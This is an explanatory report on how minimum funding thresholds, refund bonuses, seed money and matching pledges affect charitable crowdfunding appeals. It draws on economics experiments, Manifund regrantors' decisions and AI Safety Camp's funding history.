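In 1998, Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract. The organiser promises that if the appeal fails, each pledger will receive a refund and a bonus. Suppose the team asks ten donors for $1,500 each, needs all of them to agree, and offers a $100 bonus if the appeal fails. If a donor expects someone else to refuse, pledging earns them $100. If they expect everyone else to agree, pledging secures a project worth $3,000 to them for $1,500, while refusing would stop it. Pledging is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice in either case. Tabarrok makes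 the same argument with smaller sums in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), where each person pays $80 for something worth $100 to them.

Organisers have to pay the bonus about a third of the time, according to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, although in theory everyone pledges and no bonus is ever due. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok nonetheless reports good results from laboratory tests.

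The main difficulty is finding enough people who value the project above the price. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that this prevents such contracts from raising large sums under most realistic conditions. If ten donors each have an independent 90% chance of valuing the project at more than $1,500, all ten will agree only 35% of the time. With twenty donors, the figure falls to 12%. The team could require only eight of the ten pledges, but then anyone who expected eight others to pledge would do better to keep their money.

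A small nonprofit would also have trouble paying the bonuses, since it would owe them just after failing to raise money. In the example, nine pledges and one refusal would cost it $900, which a backer would need to put up in advance. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* lists these contracts among the mechanisms Manifund has tried, but Manifund's ordinary appeals offer only a refund.

A donor can also reward an appeal for reaching a minimum. An anonymous donor offered to match gifts to Mox, a workspace that Manifund runs in San Francisco, one-to-one up to $100,000, provided that Mox raised at least $50,000 (Manifund). If Mox had raised $49,000, the next $1,000 would have brought in another $50,000 from the matching donor. This gives other donors a strong reason to give when the total is near the threshold, but a much weaker one at the start, when they cannot tell whether Mox will reach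 it.

### Choosing the minimum

Crowdfunding platforms encourage applicants to keep the minimum low. *Note from Charlotte* advises users of the New Zealand platform PledgeMe to choose the smallest amount that would cover a basic budget, and to be reasonably confident of reaching it. Ulule's *What are the minimum and the maximum amount I can aim for* also recommends starting with a minimum budget and trying to surpass it, because larger sums are harder to raise. But a team's basic budget may be more than it can be confident of raising.

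In this invented example, the smallest workable version of a project costs $28,000. The team expects $8,000 from small donors and has approached three large donors, each with a 50% chance of giving $10,000. The large donors often make the same decision, so the team estimates a 20% chance that none gives, 30% that one gives, 30% that two give and 20% that all three give. The appeal therefore has an 80% chance of raising at least $15,000 and a 50% chance of raising at least $28,000.

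| Total pledges | Chance | With a $15,000 minimum | With a $28,000 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 20% | Donors get refunds | Donors get refunds |
| $18,000 | 30% | Team receives too little to deliver | Donors get refunds |
| $28,000 or more | 50% | Team can deliver | Team can deliver |

The team has a 50% chance of being able to deliver with either minimum. Choosing $15,000 raises its chance of receiving money from 50% to 80%, but in all of the additional cases it is $10,000 short.

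The lower minimum could still be right if the team has a good chance of finding that $10,000 elsewhere. Suppose the finished project would be worth $60,000 to its donors, which is $32,000 more than it costs, and that $18,000 spent on an unfinished project would be wasted. The expected gain then equals the expected loss when the chance of finding the missing money is 36%. If the chance is lower, the team should set the minimum at $28,000.

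The team can reduce the possible loss by promising not to spend anything until it has the full amount. The grant agreement already requires the team to return unspent money, but to Manifund rather than to the donors. Donors would reasonably want to know in advance what would happen to their money.

A team can also set the minimum too high by overlooking a smaller version of the project that is worth doing. Suppose one person could produce a useful pilot for $15,000, and donors would value it at $25,000, a net benefit of $10,000. If the minimum is $28,000 and the appeal raises $18,000, the donors get their money back and the pilot doesn't happen. With a 30% chance of raising $18,000, the average loss is $3,000. The team should set the minimum at $15,000 and describe the pilot in its proposal. If it describes only the full project, it may need Manifund's written consent to do the pilot instead.

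The team should subtract any money it already has from the minimum and add the fees. Manifund's *Ways to give* describes a 5% cut of donations, and bank charges may reduce the payment further. If the minimum is $28,000 and the team has $6,000 and must bear the 5% fee, it needs ($28,000 − $6,000) / 0.95, or about $23,200. It should not subtract a grant it only hopes to receive. Startnext's *Natural growth by level* recommends including staff, equipment, rent, taxes and a buffer in the starting amount, and argues that choosing this amount carefully shows donors that the team knows its costs.

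### Choosing the goal

Setting the goal too high is less risky, because a team that has reached its minimum keeps the money even if it misses the goal. The goal should be the most the team could use well, minus any money it expects from a matching pledge. AI Safety Camp set a $90,000 goal for its 12th edition and had a one-to-one matching pledge of up to $90,000. Together these would have brought in $180,000, the top of the budget on Ellen's page. A goal of $180,000 would have doubled the amount the camp appeared to need from donors.

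Donors also need to know what the money between the minimum and the goal would buy. If $28,000 would pay for a project and $40,000 would also pay for a third team member, the proposal should give both figures. Otherwise, a donor who sees the appeal after it has raised $30,000 may think the project needs no more money.

### How large donors behave near the minimum

A single regrantor can often decide whether a Manifund appeal succeeds, so a model that assumes ten equal donors fits many of these appeals poorly. Manifund has recorded 331 regrants totalling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400. One regrant of that size would meet a $15,000 minimum, but the typical regrant is much smaller.

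Some large donors top up an appeal that is close to its minimum. In 2026 Chen recommended $1,500 to bring an experiment with an AI-run company to about its minimum, leaving a small gap for other supporters. Chen disclosed having lived with the applicant and worked closely with them. Ryan Kidd, a regrantor who runs the research training programme MATS, once added $2,000 to an earlier grant so that an event's organisers could run its basic version. A top-up can release far more money than the donor contributes, but it makes a difference only if nobody else would have filled the gap.

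Other large donors give the whole minimum and then stop. Kidd gave exactly the $25,000 minimum to PIBBSS, a programme that helps academics from other fields work on AI safety. Kidd wanted to give other donors time to consider it, and thought a well-established group with a large budget needed the money less than smaller, more speculative projects did. Kidd also mentioned possibly giving much more if PIBBSS couldn't raise enough elsewhere. This approach is sensible for a donor with a limited budget, but the possibility of a larger grant gives other donors a reason to hold back.

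Kidd has paid the full cost of small projects, one of them urgent. These included two months of office space for AI-safety workers in Sydney, for about $5,000, and a weekend training course in Australia, for $14,901. Kidd also expected to know more about Australian talent than other funders did, which was a further reason to fund the course. When Kidd thought a big foundation might pay for a project, Kidd preferred to look first for projects that the foundations were less likely to support.

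A large donor who leaves part of the minimum for others to fill risks losing the project. Suppose an appeal has $20,000 in pledges towards a $28,000 minimum, and the project is worth $18,000 to the donor. Pledging $8,000 would ensure that the project is funded. Pledging $6,000 would save the donor $2,000, but on average it is the better choice only if the chance that others pledge the rest is above 83%. The risk is lower if the donor can add to the pledge on the last day. But if two large donors both plan to do this, each may decide that the other will pay.

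Waiting also deprives other donors of information. According to Manifund, the regrantor Evan Hubinger was the first to fund the research group Timaeus, and two others, Kidd and Rachel Weinberg, added money because of his grant and endorsement. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes a regrantor who gave first to almost every project they supported, most of which later received significant funding from others. This doesn't show that the early grants caused the later ones, because a regrantor with good judgement would tend to choose projects that others would have funded anyway. But when an early donor publishes their reasons, other donors can at least assess them.

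An applicant can ask a large donor to pledge early and to say whether they might give again. If the donor wants to leave room for others, the applicant should find out before the closing date whether the donor would fill any remaining gap.

### What the minimum tells a donor

An appeal can reach its minimum and still raise too little, because the applicant chooses the amount and the platform mainly checks legality and charitable purpose before approving it. In 2025, for instance, Apart Research set its minimum at a twelfth of what it estimated it needed to survive.

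Apart could reasonably accept a small amount because it was raising money elsewhere and every contribution helped. A low minimum protects donors much less when a project depends on a single appeal and is useless unless it is finished, such as a film or a conference.

A high minimum is better evidence of what a team needs. In the invented example, raising the minimum from $15,000 to $28,000 reduces the team's chance of receiving money from 80% to 50%. A team willing to accept $18,000 has little reason to take that risk. But a team may also set a high minimum because it has inflated its budget or hasn't thought of a cheaper version of the project, so a donor still has to check the costs.

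Before pledging, a donor can ask the team what it would deliver if it received only the minimum. If the team would begin a $28,000 project with $15,000 and look for the rest later, the donor should also ask who might provide the other $13,000 and when those funders will decide. A donor who finds the answers unconvincing can wait until the appeal has passed $28,000, or offer to pledge if the team increases its minimum.

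## What experiments and crowdfunding records show about thresholds

A refund makes pledging safer, but in theory an appeal can still fail when its supporters value the project at well over its cost. To find out how often this happens, economists have given people money and asked them to fund a shared project. If the group's contributions reach a threshold, which corresponds to an appeal's minimum funding, everyone receives a reward, including people who gave nothing.

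### Refunds and the size of the threshold

*Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) reports 45 sessions with business and economics students at two Canadian universities. In each session, ten students each received ten tokens per round and privately decided how many to contribute. Their group had to reach a threshold of 25, 50 or 75 of its 100 tokens. Most sessions lasted 25 rounds. If the group fell short, students got their contributions back in some sessions and lost them in others.

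The table gives the share of rounds in which groups reached a threshold of 50 tokens when students could contribute any amount. The shares are calculated from Cadsby and Maynes's session results.

| Reward per student | Group's total reward compared with the threshold | Success without refunds | Success with refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 tokens | 1.5 times | 0% | 28% |
| 11 tokens | 2.2 times | 12% | 20% |
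| 20 tokens | 4 times | 20% | 44% |
| 30 tokens | 6 times | 24% | 60% |

Each figure in the last column comes from a single group of ten, so the individual rows are unreliable, but the overall pattern is more reliable. Over the last five rounds, refunds raised a group's contributions by about 24 tokens when the threshold was 50 and by about 60 when it was 75. They made no significant difference when it was 25, since groups with a good reward often reached that threshold without refunds.

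Two groups with the smallest reward show how refunds helped. Without refunds, one group's contributions fell from an average of 39 tokens in the first five rounds to less than one in the last five, as students stopped risking their tokens. With refunds, the other group was still contributing 49.2 tokens on average at the end, but it reached the required 50 in only two of the last five rounds. Some members kept trying to give slightly less than their share. Donors to a real appeal could close such a small gap more easily because they can see the running total and add to their pledges before the deadline.

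Cadsby and Maynes found that without refunds, a higher threshold made success less likely even when they held each student's net gain constant. With refunds, they found no significant effect, but that result rests on only 11 sessions, too few to conclude that a high minimum is harmless. Among the groups with refunds and the largest net gain, one reached a threshold of 50 tokens in 60% of rounds and another reached a threshold of 75 in 36%.

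An earlier experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) seemed to suggest that the threshold mattered little without refunds, at least in later rounds. *Donor Coordination in Project Funding* (Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi, 2014) reports that, across all rounds without refunds, groups in that experiment succeeded 31% of the time when the threshold was 44% of their money, 27% when it was 87%, and 15% when it was all of it. But Cadsby and Maynes point out that the net gain per person more than doubled between the lowest threshold and the highest, which probably hid some of the harm from raising the threshold. Similarly, raising an appeal's minimum from $15,000 to $28,000 requires more money from donors but may also offer them a much better project.

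Cadsby and Maynes also found that groups did better when students could give any amount than when they had to give all ten tokens or none. If the threshold was 50, students who could choose their amount could each give five. Under the all-or-nothing rule, five students had to give everything while the other five gave nothing, and the group had no way to agree on which five. An organiser who asks only for gifts of $3,000 creates a similar problem, so it is safer to suggest an amount and accept others.

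These students knew exactly what success was worth to everyone and played repeatedly with the same nine people, whereas donors to a small charity have one attempt and can only guess how much others care about the project. The success rates therefore can't be used to forecast how an appeal will do. The finding most likely to apply to real appeals is that refunds help most when the minimum is large compared with what likely donors can afford.

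### Several projects competing for the same donors

Most appeals compete with others for the same money. To study this, Corazzini and colleagues put students at the University of Bologna into groups of four and gave each student 55 tokens a round for 12 rounds. A project needed 132 tokens, or 60% of the group's money, and students lost whatever they gave to a project that fell short. Groups with one project funded it in 80.6% of rounds, while groups with four identical projects funded one in 47.9%. A group had enough tokens for only one project, so each of the four had about a 12% chance of being funded.

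Students facing four projects also gave less, an average of 28 tokens each compared with 37 for students facing one. The gap in success rates was largest in the first round, when nine of the 12 groups with a single project funded it and none of the 12 groups with four projects funded any. The gap narrowed as students gained experience. In the last four rounds, the success rate was 79% for groups with one project and 56% for groups with four, a difference that could have been chance with so few groups.

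When one of the four projects offered a higher reward than the rest, groups did as well as when there was only one project. When the computer recommended one of four identical projects at random, groups succeeded in 63% of rounds, which is too close to the other results to say with confidence that the recommendation helped. When one project stood out because it offered a lower reward, students ignored it and spread their money across the other three, though they would have earned more by all backing the worse one.

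Giving students more tokens solved only part of the problem. In another version of the experiment, they had enough to fund all four projects. Their groups funded at least one project in 77% of rounds but all four in 24%.

This may not apply to a platform such as Manifund, where donors can see running totals and get refunds. Corazzini and colleagues expect that refunds would make donors more persistent but would not remove the difficulty. The lending website Kiva is a counterexample. It listed more than 5,000 requests for small loans, many of them almost indistinguishable, yet only about 8% failed between June 2013 and May 2014. But some borrowers wanted less than $350, which one or two lenders could supply, and lenders expected to get their money back. Having many rivals is probably a more serious problem when each project needs several donors who can each support only one or two projects.

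A pooled fund can reduce this problem by choosing for its donors. *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods* (Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, 2019) describes community chests, which collect money for many local charities, as doing this.

### Bonuses for early pledges

Economists have also tested Tabarrok's idea of paying a bonus to people who pledged to an appeal that fails. Cason and Zubrickas studied a bonus set as a percentage of the pledge in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017). People responded broadly as the theory predicts, though with some systematic deviations. In a later experiment, *Donation based crowdfunding with refund bonuses* (2019), the bonuses substantially increased the success rate when people could choose among several projects.

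Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested conditions closer to those of a real appeal. Ten people had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, and several campaigns ran at once. They could pledge at any time, watch the total rise and pledge again. Each person knew only what the project was worth to them. On average, the project was worth 600 to the whole group, twice its cost, as in the earlier example of ten donors and a $15,000 project.

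Without bonuses, campaigns that started slowly usually failed by a wide margin, and people did not rush to rescue them near the end. Every project in the experiment was worth at least 469 to its group, so people were failing to fund projects that were clearly worth the cost. On a real platform, a slow start might instead mean that few donors like the project.

Cason and colleagues then offered a 20% bonus on pledges made in the first minute, payable only if the campaign failed. With the bonus, the success rate was more than one and a half times the rate without it. People kept pledging in the second minute, when they could no longer earn the bonus. Offering it throughout the campaign worked about as well but cost more, because many people pledged at the last moment and some campaigns narrowly missed their funding thresholds.

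An early pledge brings the threshold closer but gives the person who made it less reason to give again. Cason and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, these effects cancel out when everyone can get a refund, so the timing of pledges should not change the chance of success. They conclude that early pledges matter because people treat them as a sign that others will cooperate, and cooperate in return. The bonus also gives people a financial reason to pledge, so an early pledge without one may have a smaller effect.

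A 10% bonus would halve the sum that a small nonprofit's backer has to risk, but it was less effective in the experiment.

Offering a bonus may also be evidence of a project's quality. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants playing entrepreneurs knew whether their project was good, while investors had only unreliable information. Entrepreneurs offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones, and investors backed projects with bonuses at over three times the rate of those without. A bonus is weaker evidence for charitable donors, since a team may expect to reach its minimum, and so offer a bonus, only because it has generous friends.

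In the newest experiment, reported in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), refund bonuses also helped when a deal required several owners to sell their assets together. Cason and Zubrickas worked on all five of these studies, and Tabarrok, who invented the bonus, worked on three. Organisers would learn more from a trial by other researchers on a charitable platform than from another laboratory test.

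### Money raised before an appeal opens

*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports an experiment with real donors, run during a fundraising campaign at the University of Central Florida in late 1999. The researchers wrote to 3,000 households to raise money for computers at a new environmental policy centre. They randomly divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy one $3,000 computer. The letters announced different amounts of seed money (money already raised). They also told half of the groups that their gifts would be refunded if the group missed its target, and told the other half that the centre would spend the gifts on other expenses.

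| Already raised | Still needed | Donations without refunds | Donations with refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2,700 | $202 | $379, returned to donors |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $805 | $863, returned to donors |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

Households gave 5.6 times as much when the centre already had $2,000 as when it had $300. The share of households that gave rose from 3.7% to 8.2%, and the average gift rose from about $15 to $40. For each computer, an extra $1,700 of seed money brought in about $1,340 more from the public, or 79 cents per dollar. The campaign would have lost money if it had paid for the seed money itself, but a donor who had already decided to give could do considerably more good by giving first.

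When the letters announced more seed money, there was also less left to raise. Donors may have taken the $2,000 already committed as a sign of quality, or they may have thought the remaining $1,000 was within reach. An organiser who lowers a minimum from $2,700 to $1,000 without a lead donor would get only the second effect. List and Lucking-Reiley consider the first explanation promising. Seed money also worked in the groups with refunds, where it should have been unnecessary if it worked only by ruling out the outcome in which nobody gives.

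Refunds increased donations by 21%, or by 11% if a single $250 gift is excluded. They had no effect on the share of households that gave.

The centre ended up with less usable money from the refund groups, $1,775 compared with $2,492, because two of the three missed their targets. An established organisation that can put any donation to good use may therefore do better without refunds. But $800 towards a film or conference that costs $3,000 may achieve nothing.

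List and Lucking-Reiley wrote to people who had never supported the centre, and the campaign lost over $1,000 after mailing costs. A small AI-safety appeal usually depends on a few people who give thousands of dollars and can question the team directly. These donors have better ways to judge the team's quality than the percentage already raised, so seed money may influence them less.

### Large donors and matching pledges

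An organiser with one large donor can ask for that donor's money at the start of an appeal or at the end. *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?* (Corazzini, Cotton and Longo, 2025) compared these choices in an experiment with 360 participants in Venice. Each group of four had one richer member with 76 tokens and three others with 48. They could choose among 12 projects that each needed 132 tokens, and there were no refunds.

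In half of the groups, the three poorer members had three equally attractive favourites. These groups funded a project in 48% of rounds when everyone gave at once, 63% when the richer member gave last and 76% when the richer member gave first. In the other groups, the poorer members shared a single favourite. These groups funded a project in 59% of rounds when everyone gave at once, 79% when the richer member gave last and 71% when the richer member gave first. Each arrangement had only 15 groups, so the difference between 79% and 71% could easily be due to chance.

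So an early gift seems most useful when supporters have not settled on a project. It also gives the large donor a lot of influence. When the richer member went first and the others had several favourites, groups funded the richer member's choice in 60% of rounds and one of the others' favourites in 16%. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues' earlier experiment, *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, also found that groups tended to fund the project their wealthiest member preferred. A regrantor who gives first may be deciding which projects other people fund, so they have good reason to compare several before announcing a choice.

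Giving last worked in Venice, but the conditions were favourable because everyone knew that the richer member would have a turn. If a donor plans to rescue an appeal but tells nobody, other donors don't have that reassurance. It would be better for the donor to write on the appeal's page, "I will add $6,000 if others pledge $22,000."

A matching pledge also promises later money, but donors have good reasons to doubt that their gift will increase what the matching donor spends. Suppose someone offers to match donations up to $10,000. If other people give $14,000 anyway, they use up the whole match, and another $500 adds nothing to it. If they give only $6,000, another $500 should release $500 of matching money, but the matching donor may have intended to give the full $10,000 regardless.

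A cautious donor might estimate a 50% chance that the match will not run out and a 40% chance that the matching donor would withhold unclaimed money. Each dollar given would then bring in 20 cents of matching money on average, instead of the advertised dollar. Even those 20 cents might otherwise have gone from the matching donor to another project.

The matching donor can answer some of these doubts by publishing the cap, the amount already claimed and what will happen to any unclaimed money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's terms are fairly convincing because it pays only against documented outside donations. But it would probably spend unclaimed money on other grants, so someone who gives to a matched project is partly choosing where the fund's money goes. Donors therefore have a reason to take up the match if they think the project is better than the fund's other options, but much less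 reason if they trust the fund's judgement equally across its grants.

Corazzini and colleagues suggest using seed money when donors are scattered across projects, and a match when donors already agree on a project but worry that it will fall short. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test matching. The richer group member could see what others had given and then choose any amount, whereas a matching donor commits to a formula in advance.

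### Success rates on crowdfunding platforms

In August 2013, about 56% of projects on Kickstarter failed to get funded, compared with 33% on Indiegogo, according to figures that Corazzini and colleagues cite. Kickstarter uses an all-or-nothing rule, while Indiegogo has let some campaigns keep whatever they raise. That rule alone doesn't explain Kickstarter's higher failure rate, because Kiva also paid out only when a request was fully funded, and 92% of its requests succeeded.

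The platforms attract different projects, and where organisers can choose a rule, different kinds of organisers choose each one. This can make one rule look more effective than it is. If 100 established teams each have a 60% chance of reaching their goal under any rule, and 100 newcomers each have a 20% chance, the results depend on who chooses which rule. When 80 of the established teams and 20 of the newcomers choose an all-or-nothing appeal, 52% of those appeals should reach their goal, compared with 28% of the others, even though the rule does not change any team's chance of success.

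The bias can also go the other way. A team that needs $28,000 for a conference has to insist on the full amount, while a team that writes reports can use $5,000 to write one. If conferences are harder to fund than reports, all-or-nothing appeals will look less effective than they are.

Choosing an all-or-nothing rule may still give donors useful information, much as a high minimum does. Cason and colleagues cite an argument by Cumming and co-authors that all-or-nothing campaigns are a better sign of quality than campaigns that keep whatever they raise. The information comes from the team's willingness to risk getting nothing, so donors would learn nothing from the rule if a platform forced every team to use the same one.

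The effect of a founder's popularity is similarly hard to separate from that of early money. Mollick (2014), which Cason and colleagues cite, found that a founder with ten times as many Facebook friends was twice as likely to run a successful campaign. Other researchers attribute this advantage to the early contributions that a large network brings. Well-connected founders may also be more capable or have more appealing projects, so collecting online contacts just before a launch may not bring the same benefit.

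Reaching the goal does not guarantee that a team will deliver. Cason and colleagues cite the Coolest Cooler and the Pebble watch as crowdfunded products that disappointed backers on performance or price, or never arrived. One proposed remedy is to close a campaign as soon as it reaches its threshold, so that the company has to earn the rest of its income from sales after buyers can see the product. A research group or training programme usually has nothing to sell later, so its donors need to check the plan before they pledge.

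### Planning an appeal

An organiser can start by listing the people who might realistically give and the most each could afford. If a project needs $28,000 and the list totals $80,000, the minimum is 35% of what those donors could give. If the list totals only $37,000, the minimum is about 75%. Cadsby and Maynes's groups faced that proportion in their hardest sessions and succeeded in only 24% of rounds, even with refunds. The success rate will be different for real donors, but an organiser in that position should look for more donors or a cheaper version of the project before opening the appeal.

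The next step is to arrange some early pledges. A fundraising manual quoted by List and Lucking-Reiley recommends having 40% to 50% of the goal before going public, or $11,200 to $14,000 for a $28,000 goal. If these early donors want refunds if the appeal fails, they can pledge on the first day, and the minimum should stay at $28,000. Only money that the team can keep even if the appeal fails should lower the minimum, and the page should explain where that money came from.

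If a campaign's total is still low halfway through, the organiser should contact large donors, because the laboratory campaigns rarely recovered from a slow start on their own and a regrantor needs time to read the proposal.

It also helps to check which other appeals donors will see that month. If three other groups are raising money for similar training programmes, the organiser can explain what this one does better or ask the others about running a joint programme. A later closing date may also help. Donors often cannot use money pledged to one appeal elsewhere until that appeal closes, so an organiser whose appeal stays open a few weeks longer can approach people who have just received refunds.

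Donors can help a project reach its minimum by agreeing to fund the same one. Suppose four donors have $5,000 each and are considering four similar projects, each with a $15,000 minimum. If each donor backs a different project and nobody else gives, none of the projects gets funded. If they all back the same project, they can fund it for $3,750 each and have $5,000 left between them. The simplest way to agree is for one donor to read all four proposals and publish a choice, with reasons, early enough for the others to object.

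## How AI Safety Camp fitted its programme to the money it raised

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which newcomers to AI safety spend three months in small teams on a research or campaigning project. Someone with relevant experience proposes each project, improves the plan with the organisers' help and chooses the team. Everyone works about ten hours a week, often alongside a job or degree. The camp doesn't pay for a venue or flights, so almost all its money goes on organisers' salaries and participants' stipends. This makes it easier to scale down than most programmes, and its organisers have published what they would run at several levels of funding.

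### The unpaid ninth edition

By July 2022 the camp had received about $600,000 in grants. EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* attributes $290,000 of this to the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, and the organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. In June 2023 they also froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors ran the ninth edition, from January to April 2024, as volunteers.

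The organisers described that edition as running without funds, but according to Manifund's *10th edition of AI Safety Camp*, they had $99,000 left from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that they could spend only on stipends. They could therefore pay participants but not themselves.

Ellen, who signs forum posts as Remmelt, appealed to the public for funding in January 2024. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) warned that they had no personal savings left to support another period of unpaid work and would not run a tenth edition without funding. Five donors had pledged about $7,000 on Manifund, but their pledges would lapse unless others added $21,000 to reach the appeal's $28,000 minimum.

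The organisers budgeted $7,000 a month for each person, so $28,000 would have paid two people for two months. They thought they might be able to run a minimal camp for that amount by helping the research leads get started and then leaving them to continue alone. The appeal also described two larger versions. For $58,000, two organisers would work for four months, with no stipends, no continuing support for teams and no time to evaluate the programme. For $313,000, three organisers would work for six months and participants would receive $185,000 in stipends.

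Two gifts of $15,000 each helped rescue the appeal. Manifund's transaction records show a first payout of $48,257, which would have been $18,257 without those two gifts. Later gifts brought the total to about $68,500, enough for the $58,000 version of the programme.

Around July 2024 Ellen announced that the organisers had found money for back pay, the tenth edition's salaries, some stipends and a trial organiser, but did not name the source. They eventually spent $189,000 on the tenth edition, including $110,000 on three organisers' salaries and $76,000 on stipends. The public appeal covered a little over a third of that total. It probably helped mainly by keeping the organisers from leaving before the rest of the money arrived.

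### Four versions of the eleventh edition

The next appeal, *Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024), described four versions of the eleventh edition and was more precise about what each sum would buy. Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, would run the camp with Ellen while Linsefors took a break. The organisers expected to have at least $21,000 left over from earlier camps.

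The table adds that surplus to each published step. The fourth column shows the total per project, and the fifth shows the extra money per extra project.

| Money raised | Projects | Total with surplus | Average cost per project | Cost of each added project | What the added money buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | $36,000 | $3,600 | $1,500 | A basic income for two organisers |
| $40,000 | 25 | $61,000 | $2,440 | $1,667 | Higher pay for both, and a full edition |
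| $70,000 | 35 | $91,000 | $2,600 | $3,000 | A third organiser |
| $300,000 | 40 | $321,000 | $8,025 | $46,000 | Participants' stipends |

The smallest version is less efficient than the next two when the surplus is counted, because the two organisers need an income however many projects they support. They needed $18,000 each, a total of $36,000, which would use up the whole surplus as well as the $15,000. The first step looks cheapest if the surplus is ignored.

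The $15,000 also would not have paid for an official edition. Ellen and Kralisch offered to support ten projects separately or perhaps hold an informal event for past participants, and they were already helping some projects in their own fields. The money would mainly have kept them from taking other jobs in 2025. They argued that keeping the camp going would cost less than rebuilding it after its organisers left. This is plausible, but a donor who gave towards the first step was mostly paying for the chance of a full camp later.

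Increasing funding from $15,000 to $40,000 offered the best value, because it added 15 projects and turned an informal arrangement into a full programme. The third organiser would have cost more per added project but would also have helped Kralisch assess technical proposals, which could have improved the other 25 projects.

The $46,000 figure for the last five projects is misleading on its own because most of that money would have gone to more than 150 participants. The organisers expected stipends to reduce their workload enough for them to take on those projects. They may also have asked for more than they needed. In the tenth edition, which had 32 projects, stipends for everyone who wanted one would have cost up to $142,000. At the same rate, 40 projects would need about $178,000, or $193,000 with the 9% administration fee. The appeal asked for $230,000.

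These calculations treat every project as equally valuable, though many donors would not. Linsefors said in the comments on Ellen's page that projects did not have to compete with one another, because the camp accepted any that met its minimum standard. A donor who thinks only a few projects matter should care more about whether those few would go ahead than about raising the number of projects from 25 to 35.

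By 21 January 2025, eleven days before the deadline, donors had pledged about $6,000 of the $15,000 minimum. Most of the gifts were small. Then one donation of $12,020 brought the recorded total to exactly $20,000, and another of $20,000 brought it to exactly $40,000, the amount needed for a full edition. The published steps probably influenced these large gifts, though the second donor may just have been matching what others had given. A few later donations took the total to about $45,000.

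The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists 27 public projects, close to the 25 promised for $40,000. But Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records a 2025 award of $90,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, plus a matching pledge of up to $110,000. The camp had much more than $40,000 available, so the 27 projects do not show that $40,000 alone would have been enough.

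### Why the organisers cut stipends first

The organisers put stipends last because they considered them the least cost-effective part of the programme. John Salter, commenting on the January appeal *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt, 2025), suspected that stipends accounted for over 80% of the cost but less than 20% of the benefit. Linsefors calculated that they made up 76% of the cost of a fully funded programme and agreed that they provided not much more than 20% of the value.

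If stipends take 76% of the money and produce 20% of the value, a dollar spent on the rest of the programme does about 13 times as much good as a dollar spent on stipends. These are averages based on a rough judgement, and a stipend that lets someone take part may be worth far more than one for a person who would have joined anyway. Linsefors thought stipends for people in low-income countries were probably cost-effective, but preferred to save for future camps before paying stipends to everyone else.

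Under the full budget, each research lead could receive $1,500 and each team member $1,000 if they said the money would help their work. At ten hours a week for 14 weeks, that is about $10.70 an hour for leads and $7.10 for team members. This would replace some wages in many countries but would not cover living costs in an expensive city.

As money became scarce, the organisers narrowed who could receive a stipend:

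- After the ninth edition, *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reported that the stipend fund was nearly empty and promised priority to people from low- and middle-income countries.
- For the tenth edition, leads could still apply for $1,500. The call for proposals, *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, warned that team members might receive money only if they came from lower-income countries.
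- For the eleventh, the 2025 version of *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual* offered no stipends at first. If a grant arrived, even leads would need to live in a low-income country to benefit.

Restricting stipends by country is simple and lets a small sum go further, but country is a crude measure of need. A well-paid engineer in a low-income country could qualify, while a carer in London with two jobs could not. The carer may also lose more by taking part, since giving up 140 hours of work at $20 an hour would mean losing $2,800 in wages.

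The rule may also affect who proposes projects. A lead starts work months before the camp, revising the plan and interviewing applicants, and then is responsible for a team. People with savings or flexible jobs can more easily do this work unpaid. Chris Leong, a former lead, said the stipend had reduced financial stress and made it easier to concentrate on the project.

There is little evidence about how many people the restriction excludes. The tenth edition still received 405 applications, up 65% on the year before, although most team members in richer countries could not expect a stipend. That total does not measure how many poorer people in those countries applied. The organisers could keep a small hardship fund open to everyone. Including the 9% fee, $10,000 would pay for nine team members.

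Another donor, Tristan Williams, thought doubts about stipends were reasonable but that the camp should obviously be able to pay its organisers. The published steps follow the same priority by protecting the organisers' time, feedback on project plans and team recruitment. Without these, the projects would probably not happen in the same form.

### Who made up the shortfall

The organisers' unpaid work subsidised the ninth edition. At their own rate, paying two people for four months would have cost $56,000, or about $350 for each of the 159 participants. Spending the full $99,000 on stipends would have added another $620 per participant. A donor who looked only at the money spent would have underestimated the cost of repeating the camp by more than a third.

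The subsidy also affects comparisons with other programmes, because one that pays market salaries will look like worse value than one whose staff have worked for free, even if both use the same amount of labour. Jay Bailey, who gave $1,000 to the eleventh edition, thought the camp was probably the cheapest way to turn money into AI-safety talent, though Bailey described this as an impression rather than a calculation. The camp may still be very good value when its organisers are paid properly.

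The later back pay made the ninth edition's subsidy partly a loan. Donors were told in the tenth edition's appeal that their money might pay for the organisers' current work as well as future camps. Someone who gave to make the next camp happen could still have been surprised that some of the camp's money was going towards the previous one.

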